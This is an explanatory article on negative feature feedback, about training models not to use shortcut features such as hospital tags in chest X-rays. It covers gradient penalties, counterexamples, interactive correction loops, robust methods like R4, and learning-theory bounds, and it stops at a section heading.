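# Telling AI models which features not to use: efficiency, reliability and the limits of human concepts

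## What does it mean to tell a model which features not to use?

Negative feature feedback is a form of supervision in which a person tells a machine-learning model which features it must not base its answers on. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's internal activity. Most models learn instead from example labels, which give the correct answer for each training example, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, but not the reason for it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as they can, and any feature of the input that improves the match can end up influencing the answers. Feature feedback can also be positive, telling the model which features matter.

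### The hospital tag

The best-known example is a pneumonia classifier that picked up on hospital tags in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training hospitals but only 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

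Much of the difference comes from which hospital took the X-rays. Of the images from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. The hospital is easy to tell from the image because technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens vary from site to site. When Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the hospital, it was right on 99.95% of the NIH images, and heat maps of what drove its answers highlighted the token in the corner.

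The pneumonia network's other scores fit this story. Within Mount Sinai alone, where the hospital is the same for everybody and gives nothing away, its AUC dropped to 0.805, and within the NIH to 0.733. The team then tested the idea directly, with training sets that differed only in the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the gap opened up in all four of the lopsided training sets.)

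Some labels in this data were wrong, because software extracted most of them from radiologists' reports, but correcting them would not have fixed the problem. For a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia, a network that relies on the lung answers "pneumonia", a network that relies on the token leans towards the same answer, and the label agrees with both. As Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, a label can only correct a model that got the answer wrong. The token also helps the network match the labels. The odds of pneumonia were about 1 to 2 at Mount Sinai and 1 to 82 at the NIH, so the best guess for an ambiguous shadow on the lung in this data depends on the hospital, and training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore encourages the network to use the token.

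Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. Shape and position predict the label equally well in the training pictures, so even a million more with the same layout wouldn't favour shape, but a few with stars in the moons' corners would.

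Position in the toy example and the tag in the X-rays are both shortcuts, meaning features that predict the answer in the training data but not where the model will be used. The difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on is called a distribution shift, and it can occur without a change of hospital. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who haven't had a drain put in yet.

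### "Look at the lung" and "ignore the tag"

A radiologist who sees what is going on can say so, for example by adding a rationale, which is a stated or highlighted reason for the label. The usual forms are a box around an object in a picture or a marked phrase in a text (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021, *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*). This is positive feature feedback, and for the X-rays it amounts to "look at the lung". An instruction to ignore the tag is negative feature feedback.

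Telling a model which features to use is not the same as telling it which to ignore. A network can respond to the lung and still let the metal tag decide its diagnosis, and a network that ignores the tag can start using another irrelevant clue. Friedrich and colleagues describe both problems. They also suspect that people find it easier to recognise a wrong reason than to know the right one. This seems true of the X-rays, since a layperson can see that a metal tag doesn't cause pneumonia, but recognising the disease in the lung takes training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give a more technical reason for telling a model what to ignore. Nobody knows in advance how strongly a model should respond to a relevant pixel, but its response to an irrelevant one should be close to zero.

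The feedback is often a mask, a grid over the input that marks the forbidden parts, and training penalises the model for responding to them. It can also be a sentence. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example in which a learner calls an animal a zebra, pointing to an earlier picture of a zebra, and the teacher replies that this is a horse because, unlike the earlier animal, it has no stripes. That teacher gives feedback only after a mistake, but a model that uses a shortcut can still answer correctly. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) calls this being "right for the wrong reasons". Its example is a classifier that recognised horses in photographs partly by a source tag in the bottom left corner, which only the horse pictures in the data carried.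 The classifier's answers were right, so labels could not correct it. After feedback on the location of the tag, its heat maps no longer highlighted the tag. Accuracy on the test photographs fell from 78% to 73%, which is roughly what one would expect if many of those photographs also carried the tag.

### Absent, unused, unrepresentable

People can easily confuse "the model doesn't use the tag" with "the tag isn't in the input" or "the model can't represent the tag."

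Cropping the corner off every X-ray removes the token but leaves other clues to the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The likely clues are differences in equipment and image processing. The experiments therefore show that the pneumonia network used information about the hospital, and the token is only the clue that a person can see. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides stronger evidence about the markers themselves. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, their classifiers' predictions moved with the markers, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

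That swap also gives a good working definition of use. If the tag stays in the picture and changing it doesn't change the answer, the model isn't using the tag. Negative feature feedback aims for this result. Ross and colleagues leave the suspect feature in the input and discourage its use, because the person who drew the mask may have drawn it badly.

A model that can't represent the tag would meet a far stronger standard, because nothing in its internal activity would differ between one tag and another. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, explain why this standard is stricter than necessary. Suppose a network computes both the colour and the shape of an object, but its final step puts weight only on the colour. A new final step trained on the same internal numbers can read off the shape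 perfectly, even though shape has no effect on the original answer. Information has to be present inside a model for the model to use it, but finding it there doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Removing unwanted information from a network is hard in any case. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) could predict the source of an X-ray from a network's internal activations with 98.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After they trained the network to hide the source, they could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy, and diagnosis in a new dataset did not reliably improve.

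Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, show how hard the distinction can be to draw. They studied vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and use many small components, called attention heads, to determine which patches to draw on. One head concentrated on the top left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After further training on diagnostic labels, it still did so in 121 of the 123, though 200 images are few for retraining a network of that size. Switching the head off in a working classifier changed predictions in 4.9% of the images where it had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more suspect heads had no specific effect either. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the text influences predictions through other, redundant parts of the network, but the results fit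 equally well with a classifier whose predictions never depended on the text. They also painted over the text, but they measured only where the head's attention went and not whether the diagnosis changed.

### Inside the network

Later work tries to give feedback directly on a model's internal numbers. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear function. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the standard vocabulary, in which each position in such a list is a neuron, its value for a given input is its activation, and the whole list is a point in activation space. In DenseNet-121, a common design for X-ray models, the last list before the answer has 1,024 numbers.

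An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that carries information the model uses. Researchers often treat it as a direction in activation space. To measure how strongly a "metal token" feature is present, they multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the assumption that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation rather than a universal law, and some features have more complicated shapes.

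Networks seem to store far more concepts than they have neurons, an idea known as superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Nearly right angles are enough if only a few features are active at any moment, because the interference between them stays small. But a single neuron then takes part in many unrelated features, so someone can't just find the token neuron and set it to zero.

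A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle this. It takes a list of activations h from the original model, which stays fixed, and rewrites it as a sum

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

Each d is a candidate feature direction from a learned dictionary, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. The dictionary has many more entries than h has numbers. Training pushes the sum towards h while keeping nearly all the z's at zero, so a handful of entries must account for each input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic.

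The entries come without names. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), people interpret an entry by collecting the inputs that activate it most, or by intervening on its direction and watching what the model does. Ablation means setting an entry to zero or otherwise removing its direction from the computation. A neat name may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what the model actually computes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats neatness and faithfulness as separate questions.

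### What has to go right

Feature feedback is worth the trouble only if it has an advantage over collecting more labels or balancing the data. In Zech and colleagues' data, when pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana nearly disappeared without any feedback about tags. Feature feedback would have to either need fewer examples than this approach or work where nobody can assemble balanced data.

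The other question is whether the method still works when people can't name what the model uses. The concept gap is the mismatch between a model's features and the concepts that people can name and recognise. A metal token is an easy case because people can name and recognise it. Schramowski and colleagues mention a harder case, the game-playing system AlphaZero, which discovered Go strategies outside traditional human knowledge.

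The answers to both questions depend on whether someone notices the feature, whether someone can specify it, and whether there is a way to make the model stop using it.

Shortcuts can be harder to notice than in the token example. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, but the team saw this only after going through images by hand. A shortcut can also go unnoticed when a model scores well. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs that MedCLIP, a medical image model, relied on chest drains to detect collapsed lung, although its AUC was a respectable 0.839. Even testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found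 that their models relied on how the patient was positioned, and that this clue carried over from one dataset to the other.

The second condition can fail even when everybody knows what the problem is. Glocker and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that networks can recognise a patient's racial identity from a chest X-ray, which expert radiologists cannot do. The instruction "ignore race" is clear, but nobody knows which pixels to put in the mask. Ross and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records to predict a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the asthmatic patients in the records had done well because they got better care. Asthma has its own column in the data, yet "ignore asthma" would still be the wrong instruction, because a good model should use asthma and exclude only the effect of the extra care.

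A model may not completely stop using a feature it is told to ignore, as Schramowski and colleagues found in a study of diseased sugar beet leaves. Their networks were detecting the disease largely from the nutrient gel around the leaf samples, so a biologist marked the whole background as off limits. A network trained on detailed spectral images then shifted its focus to the leaf, and its accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. A network trained on ordinary colour images still used the background to some extent under every setting the team tried. They judged both networks by attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an image influenced the output, and they note that their method assumes, among other things, that such explanations are faithful.

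## How is "do not use this" built into training?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. To discourage the network from using a feature, developers can add a term to the loss that grows when the output responds to that feature. They can instead leave the loss unchanged and add training examples in which the feature no longer predicts the answer.

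### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues introduced the standard version of the extra term. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. If brightening a pixel a little makes no difference to the output, the gradient for that pixel is zero. For a single training example, the loss is

loss = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d · ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

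The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The network gives class k probability pₖ, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the correct class gets a high probability. In the second term, x_d is an input feature and A is the mask, with A_d = 1 for a forbidden feature and 0 for any other. This term adds up the squared gradients with respect to the forbidden features. The third term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights θᵢ small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

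The formula uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, because this worked best in practice. The gradient of a probability itself is large near the boundary between two classes but shrinks further away, where most training examples lie once the network is confident.

Each mask applies to a single example, so a corner can be off limits in one picture and allowed in another. An example without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so people can mark only some of the data.

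Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, rather than following the usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. If the held-out data contains the same shortcut, a good score may just mean that the network is using it. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests, but with a far larger λ₁ the network ignored the labels and did no better than guessing.

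Their main test, Decoy MNIST, has become a standard benchmark. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, on which their network normally scored 96%. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. The network's test accuracy fell to 55%, and masking the squares restored it to its normal level.

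Ross and colleagues also generated masks automatically. They trained a network without a mask, masked the features with the largest gradients, trained a second network under that mask, and repeated the process. This produces several models that rely on different features. An expert can then choose between them, which requires recognising a good model but not marking up any images. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to get rid of the shortcut.

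### An example with two features

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a very small model. Suppose the model computes

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The correct answer is always x₁, and x₂ is a shortcut that equals x₁ in every training case. The output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is therefore (w₁ + w₂)x₁ in training, so any weights that sum to 1 fit the labels perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). More cases of the same kind don't narrow the choice, because they repeat the same equation. Weight decay favours the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.5, 0.5).

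The gradient of f with respect to x₂ is w₂, so forbidding x₂ adds λ₁w₂² to the loss. Among the weights that fit the labels, the loss is now lowest at

w₂ = λ₂ / (λ₁ + 2λ₂), with w₁ = 1 − w₂

Without the penalty, this gives w₂ = 0.5, as before. When λ₁ is eight times λ₂, w₂ falls to 0.1, and the weights approach (1, 0) as λ₁ grows further.

Suppose the shortcut reverses after training, so that x₂ = −x₁. When x₁ = 1, the correct answer is 1. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs 0, and the model with weights (1, 0) outputs 1. The model with a moderate penalty, (0.9, 0.1), outputs 0.8 because it still uses the shortcut a little.

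### Changing the forbidden part

One extra training case would also have solved the problem. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 and the label is 1, the weights must satisfy w₁ − w₂ = 1 as well as w₁ + w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. Such a case is called a counterexample, a copy of a training example with the same label but a different value for the forbidden feature.

Schramowski and colleagues make counterexamples by randomising the forbidden part, changing it to another value, or replacing it with the same part of another example from the same class. Replacing it this way achieves nothing if that part is identical in every example of the class. The method works for any model, including those without gradients. They tested it on pictures of clothing with decoy squares in the corners. Without corrections, a network scored 48% on test images with random squares. One counterexample per training image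 raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, the same score as the gradient penalty.

In the two-feature model, randomising x₂ and penalising its gradient come to the same thing. If random noise r with an average of zero replaces x₂, the average squared error is

(w₁ − 1)² · average of x₁² + w₂² · average of r²

The second part is a penalty on w₂², and the strength of the noise acts as λ₁. The two methods differ in a neural network because a counterexample can change the forbidden feature by a large amount, while a gradient describes only very small changes.

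The noise has to destroy the information, though, which is harder when the forbidden part is large. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) work through a case with one slightly noisy relevant feature and D forbidden features that each reveal the answer exactly. Training adds separate random noise to each forbidden feature. A linear model then gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D), where K measures how precise that feature is. With K = 10, the weight is 0.91 for one forbidden feature, 0.5 for ten and 0.1 for ninety. The noise cancels out when the model averages over many forbidden features, so the average remains a good clue. The same problem arises with a grey square if each pixel gets its own noise, because the average shade survives. Replacing the whole square with one from a random image avoids this.

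Someone also has to choose a replacement for the forbidden part, and a sensible replacement for a patch of pixels doesn't work for a column of hospital records. Ross and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer gradients.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, nevertheless found that changing the input worked better than penalising attributions. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, and a tint over the whole image. They then tested networks on images with the shortcut randomised. Extra training on copies that showed only the object improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 points for attribution penalties. The gains were smaller and less consistent for the tint, because removing the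 background eliminates a corner square but leaves the tint on the object.

### Correcting a model in a loop

A mask or a counterexample is only possible once somebody knows what to forbid. Schramowski and colleagues combine finding the shortcut and correcting it in a procedure they call explanatory interactive learning:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Pick an example, and show a person the model's answer together with an explanation, such as a heat map of the parts that influenced it.
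3. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong, and marks any highlighted part that should not matter.
4. Turn the marks into counterexamples or a mask, add them to the training data and train again.

The loop continues until the person runs out of time or the model is good enough.

It builds on active learning, an older method in which a model picks examples and asks a person to label them. When the model's answer is wrong, the person supplies the correct label, as in active learning. When the answer and the explanation are both right, there is nothing to correct. Unlike active learning, the method also lets the person correct a wrong explanation for a right answer. In the horse example, the person can mark the source tag because the heat map shows it.

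People can check only a fraction of a large dataset, so it matters which examples they see. Active learning often picks the ones where the model is least certain. That seems a poor way to find shortcuts, because a model with a reliable shortcut is usually confident. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) tried an alternative in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, using networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. Shortcuts tend to be simple, so the researchers picked the examples where the gradients were most concentrated on a few points.

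The results were mixed. On a dataset of digits turned into graphs, picking examples with uncertain answers did worse than picking at random for all four types of network tested, which fits the argument above. But on an artificial dataset, it was the best method for two of the four. Picking examples with concentrated gradients beat random choice in four of the eight combinations of dataset and network, and accuracy on the artificial data often varied by more than ten points between runs. So far there is little evidence that this way of choosing examples saves much work.

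The loop also depends on a faithful explanation, because if the heat map misses the shortcut, the person has nothing to mark.

### Why the gradient at one point is a weak signal

The gradient penalty applies only at the training examples. This is enough for a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere, but a neural network can be flat at every training example and steep in between.

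A small change to the two-feature example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are either both 1 or both −1 in every training case, and that the model computes

f = (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

This gives 1 when x₂ = 1 and −1 when x₂ = −1, so it fits every label. Its gradient with respect to x₂ is 3(1 − x₂²)/2, which is zero at both values. So the prediction error and the gradient penalty are both zero, even though the model uses only the forbidden feature and would get every answer wrong if the shortcut reversed.

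Heo and colleagues prove a more general result for Gaussian processes, a standard family of random smooth functions. Even if the gradient for the shortcut feature is forced to be zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output. The change is small only if the functions are very smooth. A neural network is usually made smoother with stronger weight decay, but this also weakens its response to the features it should use. Heo and colleagues saw the same problem in a small network with two inputs. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay straightened it.

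The gradient penalty on its own can also shrink the gradients of all features, not just the forbidden ones. Heo and colleagues found signs of this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the decoy fills half the image. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient in the decoy half was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient in the digit half. To prevent this, Younesian and colleagues divide the squared gradients of the forbidden features by the squared gradients of all features, so that shrinking them all equally doesn't lower the penalty.

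Weight decay may account for much of the penalty's success. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) varied both the strength of weight decay and the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks. The older methods' accuracy on their worst digit depended heavily on weight decay but hardly at all on the share of images with masks.

Other kinds of explanation can show what the gradient misses. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) applied the gradient penalty to a network trained on Decoy MNIST. Heat maps of the input gradients, which the penalty targets, then highlighted none of the decoy square. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a layer deep inside the network, still highlighted 13% of it, down from 39%. LIME, which hides chunks of the image and records how the answer changes, still highlighted 32%, down from 60%.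 The network was as accurate as one trained without decoys, so some of the remaining highlighting may be noise in these methods rather than real use of the square.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object to adding the penalty to the loss at all. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but the direction that improves the answers may be opposite to the one that improves the explanation. The two can then cancel out and leave the network stuck. This conflict can also slow training, and some of it is unavoidable because using a shortcut improves the fit to the training labels.

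Their alternative uses positive feedback and repeats two steps in turn. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second trains one added layer so that the full image produces internal activity similar to what the network produces when shown only the part a person has highlighted. They also argue that if people already know the shortcut, it is simpler to remove it from the data, which works for a corner square but not for a tint.

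### Penalising the worst gradient nearby

Heo and colleagues respond to the problem by looking for the most damaging counterexample. For each training example, they search for the change to the forbidden features that most increases the prediction error, and then train the network to give the right answer anyway. Ghitu and colleagues apply the same idea to the gradient itself. Their method, R4, is short for "robustly right for the right reasons", and its loss for one example is

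loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction error, m is the mask, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The term m ⊙ ξ changes only the forbidden features. The network's gradient at the changed input is ∇f, and multiplying it by the mask keeps only the part for the forbidden features. The loss therefore penalises the largest gradient for the forbidden features at any input reached by changing only those features, within a distance ε of the training example.

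The curved model above is now penalised, because its gradient is zero at x₂ = 1 but reaches about 0.3 within 0.1 of that point. If the forbidden gradient never exceeds δ within the neighbourhood, moving the forbidden features a distance r inside it is guaranteed to change the output by at most δ times r. (Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly looser bound.) The guarantee holds only inside the neighbourhood, so ε should be large enough to cover the values that the shortcut can realistically take. A large ε is reasonable here because the relevant features stay fixed.

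Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries a number of random changes and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches step by step, moving the forbidden features in the direction that changes the gradient most and pulling them back if they leave the neighbourhood. Both can underestimate the true maximum. Large networks can also learn to withstand Adv-R4's search without becoming safe against other searches.

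Cert-R4 gives an overestimate instead. It replaces each forbidden feature with a range of values, from ε below the original to ε above it, and works out the lowest and highest values that each neuron could then take. It does this layer by layer, forward through the network and then backward, to get a range that must contain every possible gradient. If even the worst gradient in that range is small, changing the forbidden features by up to ε cannot matter much.

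Cert-R4 also needs the least computation of the three methods. According to Ghitu and colleagues, it takes the equivalent of two gradient calculations per example, while Rand-R4 needs one for every random change and Adv-R4 two for every step. But Cert-R4's ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues therefore left it out of their tests on ResNet-18, an image network, and BERT, a language model, although it was usually the best method on the smaller networks.

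The formula penalises the size of the worst gradient, but the approximations, as the paper writes them, measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training example. In the linear model with weights (0.5, 0.5), the gradient for the shortcut is 0.5 everywhere, so penalising only the change would leave the shortcut in place. To match the formula, an implementation must also penalise the gradient at the training example.

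The methods need a further change for text, because a word cannot be altered by a small amount. Rand-R4 replaces the forbidden words with random others from a list of suspect words, and Adv-R4 picks the replacement that produces the largest gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the word inside the model. The person giving the feedback therefore has to supply a list of suspect words rather than a region of an image. Ghitu and colleagues tested this on film reviews, adding "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to the start of every negative one.

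## How many example labels is one statement about a feature worth?

Drawing a mask or listing suspect words takes time that a person could spend labelling more examples. Learning theory gives exact comparisons between the two kinds of feedback for idealised teachers, and experiments with human annotators give rougher ones.

### Learning from corrections

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) sets out the protocol behind most of the theory. A learner sees examples one at a time, labels each one, and cites an earlier example with the same label as its reason. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that the new example has and the earlier one lacks. For instance, if the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives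 in water.

Some mammals live in water too, so this feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals. It only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. The theory assumes that the examples fall into m such groups, which the learner doesn't know. Everything in a group has the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, some feature is true of everything in one and nothing in the other. Any decision tree with m end points fits this description. Each end point is a group, and the feature that separates two groups is the question where their paths split.

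The algorithm keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to one past example and consists of conditions that a new example must meet to get the same label. An example that meets no rule gets a default label, which is the label of the very first example. The learner changes the list only after a mistake:

1. If the default label was wrong, it adds a rule for the new example, with the teacher's feature as the only condition.
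2. If a rule gave the wrong label, it adds the opposite of the teacher's feature to that rule's conditions.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran this on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes. The first animal was a frog, so the default was "amphibian". When the learner called a herring an amphibian, the program standing in for the teacher replied that a herring has no legs, and "no legs" became the rule for fish. That rule then misclassified a sea snake, a reptile without fins, as a fish, so it became "no legs, and fins". The learner made 14 mistakes before its list was right, although the program picked at random from the features that separated the two animals being compared.

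Every mistake adds exactly one condition to one rule, so the number of mistakes equals the total number of conditions. Two observations limit that total:

- There are at most m rules. The teacher's features separate whole groups, so everything in a group meets the rule that belongs to one of its members. The learner only creates a rule for an example that meets none of the existing ones, so it never creates a second rule for the same group.
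- Each rule has at most m conditions. It starts with one, and each later condition permanently excludes the whole group of the example that the rule got wrong. There are only m − 1 other groups to exclude.

The learner therefore makes at most m² mistakes, whether there are 21 features or infinitely many. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit falls to km, because a rule never needs the same condition twice and can't contain both a feature and its opposite. For ten groups and four features, the limit is 40 mistakes instead of 100.

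The worst case can't be improved much. Dasgupta and colleagues show that, with m groups, their algorithm can make (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 mistakes or more, which is 36 for ten groups. Dasgupta and Sabato later proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that the worst-case number of mistakes grows in proportion to m² for every algorithm.

### One statement against infinitely many labels

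The Littlestone dimension is the usual measure of how hard a problem is to learn from labels alone. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The adversary chooses the examples one at a time and declares each of the learner's answers wrong, but at least one candidate rule must fit all the labels given so far. Bar Oz and colleagues define a corresponding dimension for feature feedback, in which the adversary must also supply features that some teacher could have given. They prove that this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee without making random choices.

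They then construct a problem in which the two dimensions are as far apart as possible. Each example is an infinite list of 0s and 1s, and its label is the entry at one fixed position unknown to the learner. At the start, the learner knows only that the list of all 0s is labeled 0 and the list of all 1s is labeled 1.

With labels alone, the adversary presents a list with 0 at half of the remaining positions and 1 at the other half. Whichever label the learner gives, the adversary declares the other one correct, which still leaves infinitely many possible positions. The adversary can repeat this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. With feature feedback, the learner answers 0 every time and cites the list of all 0s. The teachers in this problem always name the entry that decides the label, so the first mistake reveals the position. The learner therefore makes at most one mistake,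 and the feedback dimension is 1.

The gap is much smaller when the number of positions is finite. With 1,024 positions, the adversary can halve the possibilities only ten times, so the learner that gets only labels makes ten mistakes and the other makes one. Each doubling of the number of positions adds one mistake for the learner that gets only labels.

Feature feedback can also save computation. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that some rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" are easy to learn from their kind of feedback, while learning such rules from labels alone is computationally intractable in general.

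### Teachers who make mistakes

These guarantees assume that the teacher is never wrong. When the teacher gives only labels, errors do fairly little harm. If k labels are wrong, a good learner makes about k mistakes because of them, plus a number that grows more slowly than k.

A teacher's errors can cause far more mistakes with feature feedback. Bar Oz and colleagues consider a problem with feedback dimension d and a teacher who breaks the protocol in at most k rounds. Their algorithm restarts from scratch whenever it has made more than d mistakes, which can only happen if the teacher has made an error. It makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. They also construct problems in which every algorithm makes at least (k + 1)d − k − 2. With d = 10 and k = 5, these bounds are 65 and 53, compared with 10 for a perfect teacher, so a single error can cause nearly d further mistakes.

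Their construction borrows secret sharing from cryptography, which splits a secret into pieces so that any d of them are enough to recover it, while d − 1 give no information about it. Each feature from the teacher is one piece, and the pieces can be combined to recover the secret only if the learner cited the same earlier example each time. If that example was mislabeled, the pieces are useless, and the learner can't discover this until it has made d mistakes.

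This rules out a guarantee that learning from labels provides. A learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond the k that the teacher's errors account for. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero. For labels alone, such an algorithm exists whenever the Littlestone dimension is finite. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this for every feature feedback problem, even if the feedback dimension is only three. It remains possible for some problems, but nobody yet knows which properties of a problem make it possible.

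Dasgupta and Sabato show that treating each error as a small group of its own fails in the model with m groups. Suppose all animals have the same label except one, which a teacher has mislabelled. Without the error, one group would be enough. But the theory requires a single feature to separate the odd animal from each group with a different label, so the other animals may have to be split into as many groups as there are features. The limit on mistakes then depends on the number of features again.

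Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler remedy by deleting any rule that reaches m conditions. In this version a rule starts with no conditions and a sound rule never needs more than m − 1, so a longer one must result from an error. The algorithm makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, or 140 for ten groups and five errors. If every group has its own label, another algorithm reduces the expected number to at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k. Each error then adds at most six mistakes, however many groups there are, but for ten groups this limit is lower than the first only when there are at least 23 errors.

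### What ruling out a feature saves

In all of these results, the teacher names a feature that matters. Even when the teacher replies that a horse has no stripes, the learner finds out that stripes matter, because they distinguish a horse from a zebra. An instruction to ignore a feature only rules out one candidate. In the problem with the unknown position, a teacher could rule out a million positions one by one and still leave infinitely many.

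The same imbalance appears in ordinary statistical learning. Suppose only s features out of d are relevant. For many standard methods, the number of labels needed to find them and fit their weights grows in proportion to s·ln d. With 10 relevant features among 10,000, s·ln d is 92.10. If someone names ten irrelevant features, d falls to 9,990 and s·ln d to 92.09. To halve it, they would have to name 9,900 irrelevant features. But if they name the ten relevant ones, the labels only have to determine ten weights.

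This calculation assumes that enough labels will eventually separate the relevant features from the rest. That assumption fails if a shortcut matches the answer perfectly in the training data, as position did in the pictures of stars and moons. In that case, more labels from the same source cannot replace an instruction to ignore the shortcut.

Most real shortcuts fail on some examples, and the number of labels the instruction is worth depends on how often that happens. If a hospital tag doesn't match the diagnosis in 1% of X-rays, 300 labels have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample. At 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 labels to have the same chance. A large network may need many counterexamples, because it can memorise a few and keep using the tag for everything else.

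### What annotators' time buys

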